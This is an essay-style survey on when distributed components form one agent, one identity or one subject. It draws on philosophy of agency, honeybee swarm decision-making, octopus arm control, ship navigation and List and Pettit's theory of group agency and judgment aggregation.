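# Distributed control and the boundaries of an agent: when many components are one agent, one identity or one subject

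## The question, and the three things "one" can mean

Distributed control is control in which no single component does all the sensing, deciding and correcting. Cells in a body, bees in a swarm, employees in a firm and programs on many machines all divide this work. People still speak of the body, the swarm or the firm as one thing that acts, saying for example that a firm signs a lease or a swarm picks a nest site. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists have tried to say when such talk is literally true, and which of the contributors to an action are part of the thing that acts. This is difficult partly because "one" can mean one agent, the same agent as before, or one bearer of experience, and an arrangement can be one in some of these senses but not in others.

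### A system that tidies a floor

The philosopher Philip Pettit explains agency with the example of a simple robot that tidies. A version of that robot with its parts spread over a building is a useful test case. A camera on the ceiling films the floor. A program on a remote server processes the images and selects the next action. A wheeled arm drives to any object on the floor, picks it up and drops it in a bin. The power grid supplies the electricity. In the evening, a contractor empties the bin. He has his own aims, which are to earn his fee and get home by seven.

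Each of these is a component, meaning anything that contributes causally to what the larger arrangement does. Calling the contractor a component doesn't imply that he belongs to an agent. The substrate is the whole physical and social arrangement in which the control takes place, including the cables and the cleaning contract. Control means bringing something to a target state, or keeping it there, by sensing and correcting departures from that state. Here the target is a clear floor, and a dropped cup is a departure.

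Although one program makes all the choices in the tidying system, control is distributed because that program cannot see or lift anything itself. Distributed control can therefore have a centre. Whether a system without a centre can still be an agent is a separate question.

### What it takes to be an agent

Pettit defines an agent as a system whose organisation gives it goals and representations and leads it to pursue the goals in light of the representations. The tidying system's goal is a clear floor. Its representation is the map of objects that the program builds from the camera's images, and this map guides the arm. If someone tapes a life-size photograph of a cup to the floor, the arm will drive over and try to pick it up. This mistake is good evidence that the arm's movements depend on how the system represents the floor, and not just on how the floor is.

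This is a deliberately low bar. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, contrasts it with the standard of Donald Davidson, which only human beings meet: an agent needs beliefs, desires and intentions, and needs language in order to have them. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, argues that taking human intentional action as the model case makes it hard to give any positive account of simpler kinds of agency. Davidson's standard rules out swarms and sets of machines by definition, so it is a poor starting point for asking whether they are agents.

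A rival account starts from living things. In 2009 Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, proposed three conditions, each necessary and all of them together sufficient. Individuality requires that a system mark itself off from its surroundings, without an observer to do it. Interactional asymmetry requires that the system be an active source of what passes between it and its environment. Normativity requires that it regulate this activity by goals or norms of its own, so that it can fail by its own standard. (A planet cannot fail to follow the law of gravity.) They tried the conditions on five cases:

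| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten whose mother warms it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Judgments about agency apply to particular interactions. A person with a tremor is an agent when she pours tea, but the shaking of her hand is not one of her actions.

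Asymmetry took the most work to define. One candidate criterion was energy: the agent is whatever gathers and channels the power behind the movement. But a gliding bird gets most of its motion from the wind and still flies where it is going. Another candidate was statistical influence, which does badly with a diver and a man who slips off the same cliff, since for nearly the whole fall the physics is the same. Barandiaran and colleagues settled on the idea that an agent modulates its interaction with the world. In slightly simplified notation:

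dS/dt = F(S, E), under conditions Q

dE/dt = G(S, E), under conditions Q

Δp = H(S), with p drawn from Q, during an interval T

S is the state of the agent and E the state of its environment. Q is the set of conditions and constraints under which they affect each other, and p stands for some of those conditions. The equations for S and E are symmetrical, since the agent and the environment change each other. The equation for p has no counterpart, because the agent alters a condition of the interaction and the environment typically does not. The diver's leg muscles take her off the rock, and from then on gravity moves her. The interval T is included because an agent need not modulate the interaction all the time.

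The tidying system does well on this condition. All its energy comes from the grid, but so long as the current is steady, the program's output changes where and when the arm moves. The system does badly on the other two conditions. Barandiaran and colleagues remark that robots usually count as agents only because a frame holds the pieces together and an observer finds the performance useful or coherent. In their view, a system that satisfies only norms imposed from outside should not serve as a model of agency. The tidying system's norm came from whoever installed it, and nothing happens to the system if the floor stays littered. Barandiaran and colleagues do not require an agent to be alive. They allow that self-sustaining habits or social processes might qualify, so their account could count firms as agents while excluding most machines.

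So the two definitions conflict on the running example. Pettit's is the better starting point for asking where an agent ends, because it admits the disputed cases and leaves them open to argument. The stricter account is still valuable for raising the question of what makes this collection of things a single system, which Pettit's definition leaves out.

They argue that an agent must draw its own boundary because the alternative leads to a regress. If an observer has to draw the agent's boundary, something else has to draw the observer's, and so on without end. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) repeats this argument and builds on it. The argument shows at most that not every agent can get its boundary from another agent. Some still might, and artefacts are the obvious candidates.

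Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, reject the demand altogether. They split the 2009 account into four conditions (a boundary, being the source of action, having a goal, adapting to input) and argue that no one can settle whether a system meets any of them without first choosing a frame of reference. They illustrate the boundary condition with Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may or may not count as part of the person, depending on the activity. The same problem arises with learning programs. A programmer can count the random-number generator and every layer of a neural network as part of the agent, or only the last few layers, and this choice can change even the agent's best policy. For the goal condition, they note that even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having 20 degrees as its goal.

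It is hard to deny that many boundaries are available, and Barandiaran and colleagues had already granted that observers can in principle draw any line they like. They also concede that the modeller often chooses what counts as a condition of the interaction and what counts as one more variable in it. The remaining dispute is whether anything about the system favours one line over the rest. Abel and colleagues call the choice arbitrary, but they argue this philosophically, without a formal proof, and they leave open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. If some principle turned out to be defensible (they mention predictive and explanatory power as one possibility), the choice would no longer be arbitrary in any worrying sense.

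### One agent, the same agent, one subject

Suppose the tidying system is an agent, at least by Pettit's definition. Three questions about its unity are still distinct.

The first question is whether the camera, the program and the arm together form one agent at a single moment, with one set of goals and representations, or whether there are several agents or none. The second is the question of identity, which is whether the system remains the same agent over time and place when someone replaces the arm, rewrites the program or starts a copy in another building. The third is whether the system is one subject, a bearer of experience, so that there is something it is like to be that system. A system can be one in some of these senses and not in others.

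A court may be an agent without being a subject of experience. It has aims, forms a view of the facts and acts on that view. List (2018), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, accepts that corporations, courts and even whole states are agents, but tentatively argues, against a suggestion by Eric Schwitzgebel, that they have no experience. *What it might be like to be a group agent* distinguishes awareness as the use of information from awareness as experience. A corporation can be aware of economic conditions in the first sense, in that the information shapes its decisions, without experiencing anything. On this common view, a corporation is an unusual case of what philosophers call a zombie, a being that behaves intelligently but feels nothing.

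The reverse case, a subject without agency, is harder to find. The closest example in the table is the Parkinson's tremor, where the movement comes from the subject's body but is not something she does. She is an agent in the rest of her life, though, so the example separates experience from action only in that episode. A full example would be a creature that felt things but never acted.

An arrangement can also be one agent on Monday and one agent on Tuesday without being the same agent on both days. Suppose the owner wipes the server overnight and installs a program that lays the objects out in neat rows. The camera, arm and server stay the same, but the old program's goal, its map and everything else it had stored are gone. Two people can agree that there was exactly one agent each day and still disagree about whether it was the same one. Someone who traces identity through the hardware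 will say that the same agent now behaves differently, while someone who traces it through goals and memory will say that a new agent has replaced the old one.

Identity can also persist without a continuing subject of experience. Over thirty years, every judge on a court retires and is replaced. The court can still overrule its own earlier decision, which seems to require that it be the same court, even though all the subjects who took part in that decision have left. If the court is the same agent, its identity does not depend on a continuing stream of experience.

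A second copy of the tidying program could run in a building across town, with its own camera and arm. Each set-up on its own fits Pettit's definition. What the camera sees in one building has no effect on the arm in the other, which is a reason to count two agents of the same design. That reason is weaker if the two programs share a single map and plan their work together. There are two copies of the program in both cases, so we can't tell how many agents there are by counting copies.

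### Four verdicts on a component

A component is part of an agent if it helps make up the agent, rather than only affecting or supporting it. Any component may or may not be a part, and may or may not itself be an agent, so there are four possible combinations.

- The component is outside the agent. The power grid looks like this. It is an enabling condition, something the system needs in order to act, as a plant needs sunlight. A tool that the agent merely uses also belongs here, and so does a passer-by who drops litter on the floor: he is an agent, and he affects the system, but he is not working with it.
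- The component is a part with no agency of its own. The camera is the natural candidate.
- The component is a part and also an agent. Many philosophers would put the judges of a court here.
- The component is a separate agent that cooperates. This seems right for the contractor as described. He and the tidying system each do something towards a clean building, much as two neighbours can carry a sofa upstairs together without becoming a third agent.

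These placings are provisional, since each depends on a test of parthood that still needs an argument. Showing that the whole is an agent would not settle which things are parts of it. One reason is that too many wholes qualify. The camera, program and arm together have a goal, a representation and the means of acting on both. A larger collection that includes the grid still has all three. Including the contractor as well makes the collection better at its job, because the bin never overflows. Pettit's definition gives no reason to stop at any one of these collections.

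Fred Cummins argues similarly about the kitten, in a reply that Tomczyk discusses. The kitten alone is not the source of the movement that warms it. If the boundary instead encloses the whole cat family, the source is inside, and all three conditions seem to hold. A critic could object that the family is not an individual, because a mother cat does not depend on her kitten as her own organs depend on one another. But even if Cummins is right that the family is an agent, redrawing the boundary does not change what the kitten does, so it does not settle whether the kitten is itself an agent within the family.

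The difficulty also remains when we consider only one whole. Suppose a chute that empties the bin into a skip replaces the contractor. The floor stays as clear as before, and the program has the same goal and the same map, so the whole is as much an agent as it was. But the chute, unlike the contractor, has no beliefs or aims. Since the agency of the whole is the same in both cases, it cannot determine whether the component that empties the bin is an agent.

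They also don't settle whether it was a part. Tomczyk argues that a person and a device can form one autonomous agent when each continually shapes what the other does, even though only the person supplies the motive and the intention. She also allows that the person will usually describe the device as a separate thing they are using. The phone is a part with no agency of its own under the first description, and a tool outside the agent under the second.

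## Control without a central controller

In the tidying system one program makes every choice, so it is easy to say what is in charge. Some systems have no such component. A swarm of honeybees usually moves into the best home its scouts have found, although no bee has compared the options. To understand how, it helps to divide control into its parts and ask which of them need to be in one place.

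### The pieces of a feedback loop

A thermostat controls a room's temperature through a feedback loop. Someone sets a target of 20 degrees, and a thermometer measures the room's temperature. A switch compares the reading with the target and turns on a heater when the reading is lower. The heater warms the air, which corrects the temperature and changes the thermometer's reading, completing the loop.

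In *Extended Control Systems*, Gentry (2020) argues from devices of this kind that artefacts can control things. Gentry starts with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's definition of control: A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants it to be in. "Wants" need only mean that A has a goal state, so a camera's autofocus unit controls the lens. A controller can also be controlled, as when the photographer switches on the autofocus unit.

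Most of the loop is easy to spread over many components. Fifty thermometers can sense the temperature in one building, and fifty radiators can correct it. If every room has its own thermostat, the comparing is spread out too.

The target is harder to identify. Suppose the tenants set their dials anywhere between 17 and 23 degrees, and heat leaks through the walls. The building's average temperature might settle at 20.4 degrees and return there after someone leaves a window open. No dial is set to 20.4 and no device measures the average, so it is unclear whether 20.4 degrees is a target or just the temperature that results.

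A marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom after a push. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea follow the philosopher Ernest Nagel in looking for two marks of goal-directedness: persistence, the tendency to return to a path after a disturbance, and plasticity, the tendency to find that path from different starting points. They accept that even a rock falling down a well is minimally goal-directed. Control also requires sensing and correcting, which the building does for each room but not for the average across rooms.

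### How a swarm chooses a home

In late spring or early summer, a strong honeybee colony divides. The old queen leaves with about half the workers, and they hang in a cluster from a branch until they find a cavity to live in. *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms* (Seeley, Visscher and Passino, *American Scientist*, 2006) describes how a few hundred scouts do the searching for a cluster of up to 10,000 bees. A Fordham University report on Seeley's work puts the scouts at 3 percent of the swarm. The other bees keep still and save energy.

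A good home for a honeybee swarm has more than 20 litres of space and an entrance smaller than 30 square centimetres, several metres above the ground. A scout that finds a possible site flies back to the swarm and performs a waggle dance, a repeated figure whose angle and length indicate the site's direction and distance. She may dance 100 circuits or more for an excellent cavity but only a dozen or so for a mediocre one. Bees that follow her dance inspect the site themselves and dance for it only if they also judge it good enough.

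Each time a scout returns from her site, she cuts her dance by about 15 circuits. This magnifies differences in quality. A scout who starts at 90 circuits performs 90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 315 in all, while one who starts at 30 performs 30 + 15 = 45, so a threefold difference on the first visit becomes a sevenfold difference in total. Recruits bring in further recruits, and since the supply of uncommitted scouts is limited, rapid growth at one site leaves fewer for the others.

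Seeley and his co-workers tested how well swarms choose on Appledore Island, off the coast of Maine, which has almost no trees and so almost no natural cavities. They offered swarms four boxes of 15 litres and one of 40 litres. The scouts never found the large box first, but the swarms chose it in four of five trials. Yet most bees never visit any site, and most of those that do visit only one, as *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams* points out. The swarm therefore compares sites through the competition for recruits, without any bee having to compare them itself.

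Scouts also interfere with each other's dances. In *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2011) studied the stop signal, a brief vibration that one bee delivers to another. On average, the sender followed a dancer for three circuits, then touched her, nearly always with the head, and gave 2.4 signals of about a fifth of a second each. A scout that supports one site may give these signals to a dancer for another site, and a dancer that receives several of them abandons her commitment to her site.

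*A Design Pattern for Decentralised Decision Making* sets out a model of the whole process. For two equally good sites, let x₁ and x₂ be the shares of scouts committed to each, and u the share committed to neither. Then, in slightly simplified notation:

dx₁/dt = γu − αx₁ + ρux₁ − σx₁x₂

The terms stand for discovery, abandonment, recruitment and stop signals, in that order. The equation for x₂ is the same with the sites exchanged. Subtracting one from the other gives:

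d(x₁ − x₂)/dt = (ρu − α)(x₁ − x₂)

A small lead grows if ρu − α is positive and shrinks if it is negative. When the sites are tied and steady, each with a share x, the first equation gives ρu − α = (σx² − γu)/x. Without stop signals, σ is zero, so this quantity is negative and every small lead dies away. The tie breaks only if σx² exceeds γu, which means stop signals remove supporters from each site faster than new discoveries add them.

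Discover's *How headbutts and dances give bees a hive mind* reports simulations that agree with this. The simulated colony deadlocked without stop signals, and also when bees headbutted one another indiscriminately. Indiscriminate headbutting fails because it acts like a higher rate of abandonment at both sites, so the site with more supporters gains no advantage from having more bees sending stop signals.

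### Knowing when to stop

The dances usually come to favour one site before the swarm leaves, but Seeley and Visscher (2003), in *Choosing a home*, found that this agreement was neither necessary nor sufficient for piping, a high-pitched vibration with which scouts prompt the other bees to warm their flight muscles. The researchers watched the cluster and two nest boxes at the same time, and found that piping began when 10 to 15 or more scouts were at one of the boxes. In one swarm it twice began while the dancing was almost evenly split, and it later stopped under dark clouds although every dancer favoured the same box.

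The scouts seem instead to respond to a quorum, a large enough number of bees at one site. Seeley, Visscher and Passino tested this by putting five good boxes side by side instead of one. Scouts had just as much reason to visit the place, but they spread out over the five boxes. All four swarms took longer to leave, averaging 442 minutes compared with 196 when there was a single box. This is stronger evidence than the earlier correlation because the experimenters delayed the quorum itself. How a scout senses that enough others are present was still unknown.

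Piping starts about an hour before take-off, according to Rittschof and Seeley (2008), and the bees' flight muscles must warm to at least 35°C before the swarm can leave. This delay usually gives the remaining dancers time to agree on a site. Agreement does matter at this stage, because the few swarms that took off while scouts were still dancing strongly for different sites could not fly away and had to settle again.

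Every scout carries the standard for a good home and the response to a quorum. Only scouts that have visited the chosen site or followed a dance for it know its location. No single bee has the aim of picking the best available site. That aim comes from the way the local rules combine, like the building's 20.4 degrees, though natural selection has probably tuned the bees' rules to produce it. In simulations by Seeley's group, a quorum of 15 to 20 bees and a loss of 15 to 20 dance circuits per visit best balanced speed and accuracy, and these settings are close to what real bees do.

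Losing a single scout makes little difference, because scouts drop out all the time, but changing the rules has a much larger effect. In the same simulations, a smaller quorum led to faster but worse choices, and several sites reached a quorum at once when dances faded too slowly.

In most trials, Seeley and Visscher kept the queen in a small cage at the cluster. The workers chose a site, took off, and then came back to her. Like the power grid in the tidying system, she has no part in the decision, but the swarm cannot complete the move without her.

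### Arms with nerve cords of their own

Much of an octopus's control happens outside its brain. The common octopus has about 500 million neurons, and roughly two-thirds of them are in its eight arms. In *Control of Octopus Arm Extension by a Peripheral Motor Program* (2001), Germán Sumbre and colleagues report cutting the connection between an arm and the brain, then electrically stimulating the arm's nerve cord. The arm extended, with a bend travelling from base to tip, much as it does when an intact octopus reaches for something. The brain can therefore start and aim a reach without specifying what each muscle should do.

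Octopus arms also have to avoid grabbing one another. Nir Nesher and colleagues found in 2014 that the suckers of a severed arm, which stays active for about an hour, grip many objects but not octopus skin. They did grip a skinned octopus arm. A chemical in the skin apparently blocks the reflex, so the brain does not need to keep track of eight flexible arms to stop them tangling. Living octopuses sometimes seized severed arms, which suggests that the brain can override the reflex.

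The brain can guide an octopus's arm as well as override it. Tamar Gutnick and colleagues (2011) trained octopuses to push one arm through a tube and into the one of three compartments that held food. The path led out of the water, so the arm could not follow a chemical trail, but the octopus could see the food through the clear walls. Most learned the task. Information from the eyes, which goes to the brain, must have been guiding the arm.

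In that experiment, the brain supplied the target and the arm supplied the form of the movement. Arms can follow the rule against gripping other arms without any record of where those arms are. An octopus that loses an arm goes on hunting with seven and grows a replacement. The severed arm keeps some reflexes but no longer gets guidance about where the food is. The brain contributes far more to hunting than its share of the neurons would suggest, so neuron counts are a poor guide to where control lies.

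### Fixing a ship's position

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), studied how sailors on a United States Navy ship worked out its position near land. Two sailors, one on each side of the ship, took compass bearings on landmarks and telephoned them to a recorder, who logged them. A plotter drew each bearing as a line on the chart, and the lines crossed at the ship's position. Three lines rarely meet exactly, so they usually form a small triangle, whose size roughly indicates the error. The plotter then projected the ship's position at the next fix and chose landmarks for it. The team repeated this cycle every few minutes.

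The comparison takes place on the chart, which shows the planned track. Once the latest fix is plotted, anyone who can read a chart can see how far off course the ship is. An officer can then order a change of course, and the helmsman carries it out. The target here is explicit, drawn in pencil on the chart, and the people in the loop also know what it is for. But the bearing takers can do their part without knowing the track, just as a scout can do hers without knowing about the other sites.

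Keeping the record on paper makes it easier to replace people, because a new plotter can continue from the last fix, but it doesn't make equipment easier to replace. While Hutchins was aboard, the ship lost power on its way into harbour and its gyrocompass failed. For each bearing, the team then had to add the landmark's direction relative to the ship, the ship's magnetic heading and corrections for the magnetic compass. At first they did the sums in varying orders and made mistakes. Over some dozens of bearings, they settled into a stable division of the arithmetic without a central plan.

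### A market has targets but perhaps not one of its own

Markets also coordinate people without a central controller. A town's bakers bake more or raise their prices if they sell out by ten in the morning, and do the reverse if loaves are left over in the evening. The amount of bread baked follows the amount eaten, and nobody needs to add up either. This process involves plenty of sensing and correcting, and every baker and customer has a target.

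A market's target is harder to identify than a swarm's. If half the town gives up bread, output falls to a new level, and nothing in the market restores the old one. By contrast, a swarm that lands in a different wood still looks for a roomy cavity with a small entrance.

In a market, buyers want a low price and sellers want a high one. The balance between supply and demand is only the point where their efforts cancel out, not a constant target for the market, and the resulting price is often one that neither side would have picked. The scouts in a swarm all apply much the same standard to the same question, and the swarm usually makes the choice that a single scout would make if she could inspect every site. Although no individual bee or trader checks the overall result, it is therefore reasonable to credit the swarm with a goal and the market only with an equilibrium.

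### Watson's proposal

In *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, Watson (2023) asks whether a whole has more agency than its parts, rather than whether it is an agent in absolute terms. He takes the parts' goals as given and examines whether their organisation lets them do better what they already do. The sign of this is delayed gratification, in which the system accepts a loss now on the way to a larger gain later.

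Suppose twenty workers each choose the day or the night shift. Some pairs want to work together, and others want to avoid each other. Each worker switches shifts whenever that would satisfy more of his own wishes. They soon reach a rota where nobody gains by switching alone, although there may be a better one that they could reach only if several switched together. Watson calls the unmet wishes "frustration".

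Now suppose that holidays scramble the rota from time to time, so the group settles again and again. After each settling, every worker becomes slightly more attached to whatever relation he has ended up in with each of the others, same shift or different shift. If sᵢ is +1 when worker i is on days and −1 when he is on nights, and wᵢⱼ is the weight on the relation between i and j, the change is

Δwᵢⱼ = δsᵢsⱼ

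where δ is a small positive number. This is Hebbian learning, a rule from the study of neural networks, and it needs no teacher. Better rotas tend to be reachable from more starting points, so the group lands in them more often, and the learned weights make that tendency stronger. The group can also reach good rotas it has never tried, because habits formed in different rotas can combine.

To check for an improvement, one has to score the result by the workers' original wishes, leaving out the habits. Watson describes a model of self-interested agents in a social network that could pay more attention to some relationships than to others when it suited them. Total satisfaction, by the original measure, sometimes fell along the way but ended higher than it would have without the learned relationships. Watson concludes that the network has greater agency than the agents in it.

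The swarm passes part of this test if we suppose that each bee's goal is a good home. It stays on a branch, using time and energy, after its scouts have found acceptable cavities, and it usually ends up in a better one. One swarm that Seeley's group recorded took about 16 hours of dancing over three days to decide. But the relations that make the wait worthwhile, such as the fading dance and the stop signal, are largely inherited. Watson wants the organisation to come from the system's own history and not simply from its design or from outside selection. Over three days, a single swarm learns where the sites are but does not learn how to deliberate. Watson does treat evolution as a form of learning, however, so the swarm may qualify if the relevant history is that of its lineage.

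An ordinary market would fail Watson's test. If traders only react to today's price, they settle into the nearest equilibrium, and the market adds nothing to what they can do. A market in which firms build lasting relationships with suppliers might pass, provided those relationships helped traders get through temporary losses and reach outcomes they would originally have preferred. That would have to be measured in a particular market, since the social network model has no prices. A market could therefore have agency in Watson's sense without having a goal of its own, because his measure uses only the goals of the parts. For the same reason, a company that pursued a clear aim very skilfully while making its staff worse off would score badly. This suggests that Watson is measuring how well a group solves its members' problems, which can differ from how well the group pursues an aim.

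*Biological agency* objects more generally to using agency to explain biological systems. It argues against the claim that physiological mechanisms, development and natural selection cannot explain the agency of organisms. The swarm supports this objection, since dances, stop signals and a quorum explain a great deal without mentioning what the swarm wants. Watson can accept this, because he grants that a full mechanistic account may exist and asks what difference the organisation makes to the outcome.

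### Control from inside

In Babcock and McShea's view, a goal-directed thing is always inside something larger that guides it, which they call a field. For example, polarised light in the sky guides a dung beetle away from a dung pile, and a beetle that cannot see the sky gets lost. They consider a system an agent to the extent that the field guiding it is part of the system itself. A swimmer dragged out to sea by a rip current is being directed from outside. If she swims out to get away from noisy children, the movement is her own, because the brain states that direct her muscles are inside her.

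Agency then comes in degrees, and generally increases with the number and depth of the layers of control within the system. Even a hurricane has a little, because its large rotating mass of air directs the smaller eye and eye wall inside it. Babcock and McShea also accept that guidance from outside reduces agency. A bacterium that wanders and starves because there is no food to follow has more agency than one swimming up a food gradient.

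The swarm does well by this measure, because the dancing and piping that direct individual bees take place inside it. Babcock and McShea say that for many behaviours an insect colony may be the agent and a single ant mainly a part of it, although they add that the boundary can be unclear. But if we treat the swarm as they treat the bacterium, a swarm on an island with no cavities, whose scouts find nothing, would have more agency than a swarm that external cues are guiding to an excellent home. Babcock and McShea would probably accept this, since they regard agency as most useful in moderation, but it means their scale does not track how well a system pursues its goals.

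The market also has some agency on this view, because prices form across the whole market and direct the traders within it. Babcock and McShea use "control" in a weak sense that Dennett attributes to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, on which A controls B if changes in A reliably show up as changes in B. Prices meet that condition but not the stronger definition that Gentry uses, because the price system isn't trying to drive the traders into any particular state. Anyone who accepts that a hurricane has some agency has little reason to deny it to the market, but this agency would require no view of the world and no preference about outcomes.

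## What makes many components one agent

A hurricane may direct its own winds, but it is not an agent by Pettit's definition because it has no representation of the world that could be wrong. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Pettit argue that some companies, courts and churches do meet the definition, and that they are literally agents, in the same sense as a person or a simple robot.

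### The functional account

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent is a system with goals, representations of its surroundings, and the capacity to act on the two together.
2. A state counts as a goal or a representation because of what it does in the system, whatever the system consists of.
3. Some groups have states that do this work.
4. So some groups are agents.

Suppose a village trust owns a footbridge. Its deed gives it the goal of keeping a safe crossing over the river. Its minutes record what it accepts about the bridge and its bank balance. Three trustees, Ruth, Owen and Nadia, vote on what goes into the minutes, and the treasurer spends money only according to the minutes. If the minutes wrongly record that the handrail is sound, nobody fixes it. The trust acts on its representation of the bridge, just as the tidying system's arm moved towards a photograph of a cup.

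Critics can attack any of the premises. Followers of Davidson will find premise 1 too weak. John Searle would have rejected premise 2, a form of functionalism, because he held that minds depend on the biological powers of brains. Premise 3 is a factual claim that is true of some groups but not of others, such as a trust that never acts on its own minutes.

Pettit requires two kinds of robustness, so that a lucky run of sensible behaviour isn't enough to make a system an agent. First, the system must keep pursuing its goals when the particular inner states that carry its goals and representations change. If Owen resigns and a neighbour takes his seat, the trust still looks after the bridge. Second, it must keep pursuing its goals across different situations. If the builder goes bankrupt, the trust hires another, and if a flood carries the bridge away, it runs a ferry. A honeybee swarm seems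 to meet both requirements, since it can lose scouts and can choose a home in a wood it has never visited.

Pettit also excludes two systems that might behave robustly. One is a marionette that somebody works by remote control. It can get round many obstacles, but the operator's goals and representations guide it. The arm of the tidying system, considered without the program, is a marionette in this sense. A shell company can be one too. Its directors may meet, vote and sign contracts, but if they sign whatever the owner emails them, the company pursues her goals based on her view of the facts.

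The other exclusion is a look-up table, which pairs every possible input with an output that someone chose in advance. It responds sensibly to everything its maker foresaw, but it has no inner state that works like a belief and would lead to different actions under different goals. Such tables also grow very fast as they cover more facts. If the trustees wanted a binder with a decision for every combination of 20 yes-or-no facts about the bridge, they would need 2²⁰ entries, just over a million.

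The functional account can exclude the marionette only by assuming that the operator is outside the system. The puppet and its operator together have goals, representations and the means to act on them, so the account also needs a test for what counts as part of the system.

### Acting together without a further agent

Ruth and Owen are also friends, and one Saturday they paint Ruth's fence together. On Michael Bratman's account, they share an intention when each intends that they paint the fence, each intends this to come about through both their intentions and through compatible plans, and all of this is common knowledge between them. Their reasons can differ. Ruth may want a smarter garden while Owen wants company. But they can't go ahead if she insists on painting the whole fence green and he insists on white. For Bratman, the shared intention consists entirely of attitudes that belong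 to Ruth or to Owen, without a third agent that has its own attitudes about the fence.

Margaret Gilbert thinks an account like this leaves out what the participants owe each other. If two people are walking together and one turns off without a word, the other has standing to complain. Gilbert explains this by a joint commitment that the walkers make together and neither can cancel alone. She calls people with such a commitment a plural subject, and she speaks of groups as believing and intending things. But two walkers can be a plural subject without being an agent in List and Pettit's sense, because their commitment may cover only a single afternoon and give them no way to decide anything else.

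The trust's repair of its bridge is a case of group agency. After the repair, the trust still has its purpose, its accounts and its record of past decisions, and it can act on them through people who weren't there when the trustees made those decisions. When Ruth and Owen finish painting the fence, no group remains that has a view about the next fence. The boundary isn't sharp, though, and if they went on to paint every fence in the village, shared a fund and adopted rules for settling disputes, they would be well on the way to forming a group agent.

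### Three votes that do not fit together

A group agent needs representations that are consistent enough to act on. The obvious way for the trust to get them is to vote on each question and record what the majority thinks. Suppose the deed calls for a repair if, and only if, the bridge is unsafe and the trust can afford the work. Let p be "the bridge is unsafe" and q be "the trust can afford the work". The trustees judge as follows:

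| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Owen | Yes | No | No |
| Nadia | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each trustee's views are consistent, but the majority accepts p, accepts q and rejects "p and q". This happens because a different pair of trustees accepts each premise, and only Ruth accepts both. If the minutes recorded all three results, the treasurer would not know whether to hire a builder.

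The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed the pattern in courts with several judges, where it is called the doctrinal paradox. Pettit calls the general problem the discursive dilemma. Spreading the votes over several months doesn't avoid it. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, imagine a political party that decides in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. A majority may oppose those cuts even though different majorities made the earlier decisions that require them.

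### The impossibility theorem

Majority voting is not the only procedure with this problem. List and Pettit consider every possible rule that takes the members' judgments as input and returns judgments for the group. There are at least two members, and the propositions include p, q, "p and q" and its negation. To judge is simply to accept a proposition, without degrees of confidence. They assume that each member's judgments meet three standards:

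- They are complete, so that for every proposition under discussion she accepts either it or its negation.
- They are consistent, so that she never accepts both.
- They are deductively closed, so that she accepts any proposition under discussion that follows from others she accepts.

The group's judgments have to meet the same standards, and the rule that produces them has to satisfy three conditions:

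- **Universal domain.** The rule gives a result for every possible combination of complete, consistent and deductively closed judgments.
- **Anonymity.** It makes no difference who holds which judgments, so if Ruth and Owen swapped ballots the result would be the same.
- **Systematicity.** The group's judgment on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

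The theorem is that no rule can do all of this. The trustees' votes prove this for a group of three. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters counts, so the trust must treat propositions with equal support alike. Two trustees accept p, two accept q, and two (Owen and Nadia) accept the negation of "p and q". The trust must therefore accept all three propositions or none. If it accepts all three, deductive closure adds "p and q", which contradicts the negation. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "p and q", since it has not accepted the negation. Deductive closure then requires it to accept p, which contradicts the assumption that it accepts none of the three.

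Larger groups with an odd number of members face the same problem. We can add members in pairs, one who accepts both p and q and one who rejects both, and each pair adds exactly one supporter to each of the three propositions. For groups with an even number of members, the proof needs only a case in which half the members accept "p and q" and half accept its negation. The group must then accept both, which is inconsistent, or neither, which is incomplete. The proof doesn't depend on what counts as a majority, so a rule that required two-thirds support, or one that sided with the minority, would also fail.

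List and Pettit acknowledge that systematicity is a demanding condition. It prevents the trust from working out its view on "p and q" from its views on p and on q, which is how a person would normally do it.

### Ways round the theorem

If the trust gives up systematicity, it can use a premise-based procedure. The trustees vote only on p and on q, and the trust accepts whatever follows from the results. Here it accepts p, accepts q, concludes "p and q", and calls the builder. The two premises are logically independent (any combination of answers is possible), so the results of the votes can never conflict. But two of the three trustees think the conditions for a repair are not met.

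A group can even reach a decision that all its members reject. List and Pettit describe three workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these conditions, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each condition has two votes out of three, and the company will make the sacrifice if it uses a premise-based procedure, which takes a majority vote on each condition and derives the decision from the results.

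The results also depend on which propositions a group chooses as its premises. The trustees could instead keep the majority's "yes" on p and its "no" on "p and q", and infer that the trust cannot afford the work. The same ballots could therefore lead them to repair the bridge or to close it. List and Pettit point out that there is no independent way to tell premises from conclusions, and members may disagree about which are which.

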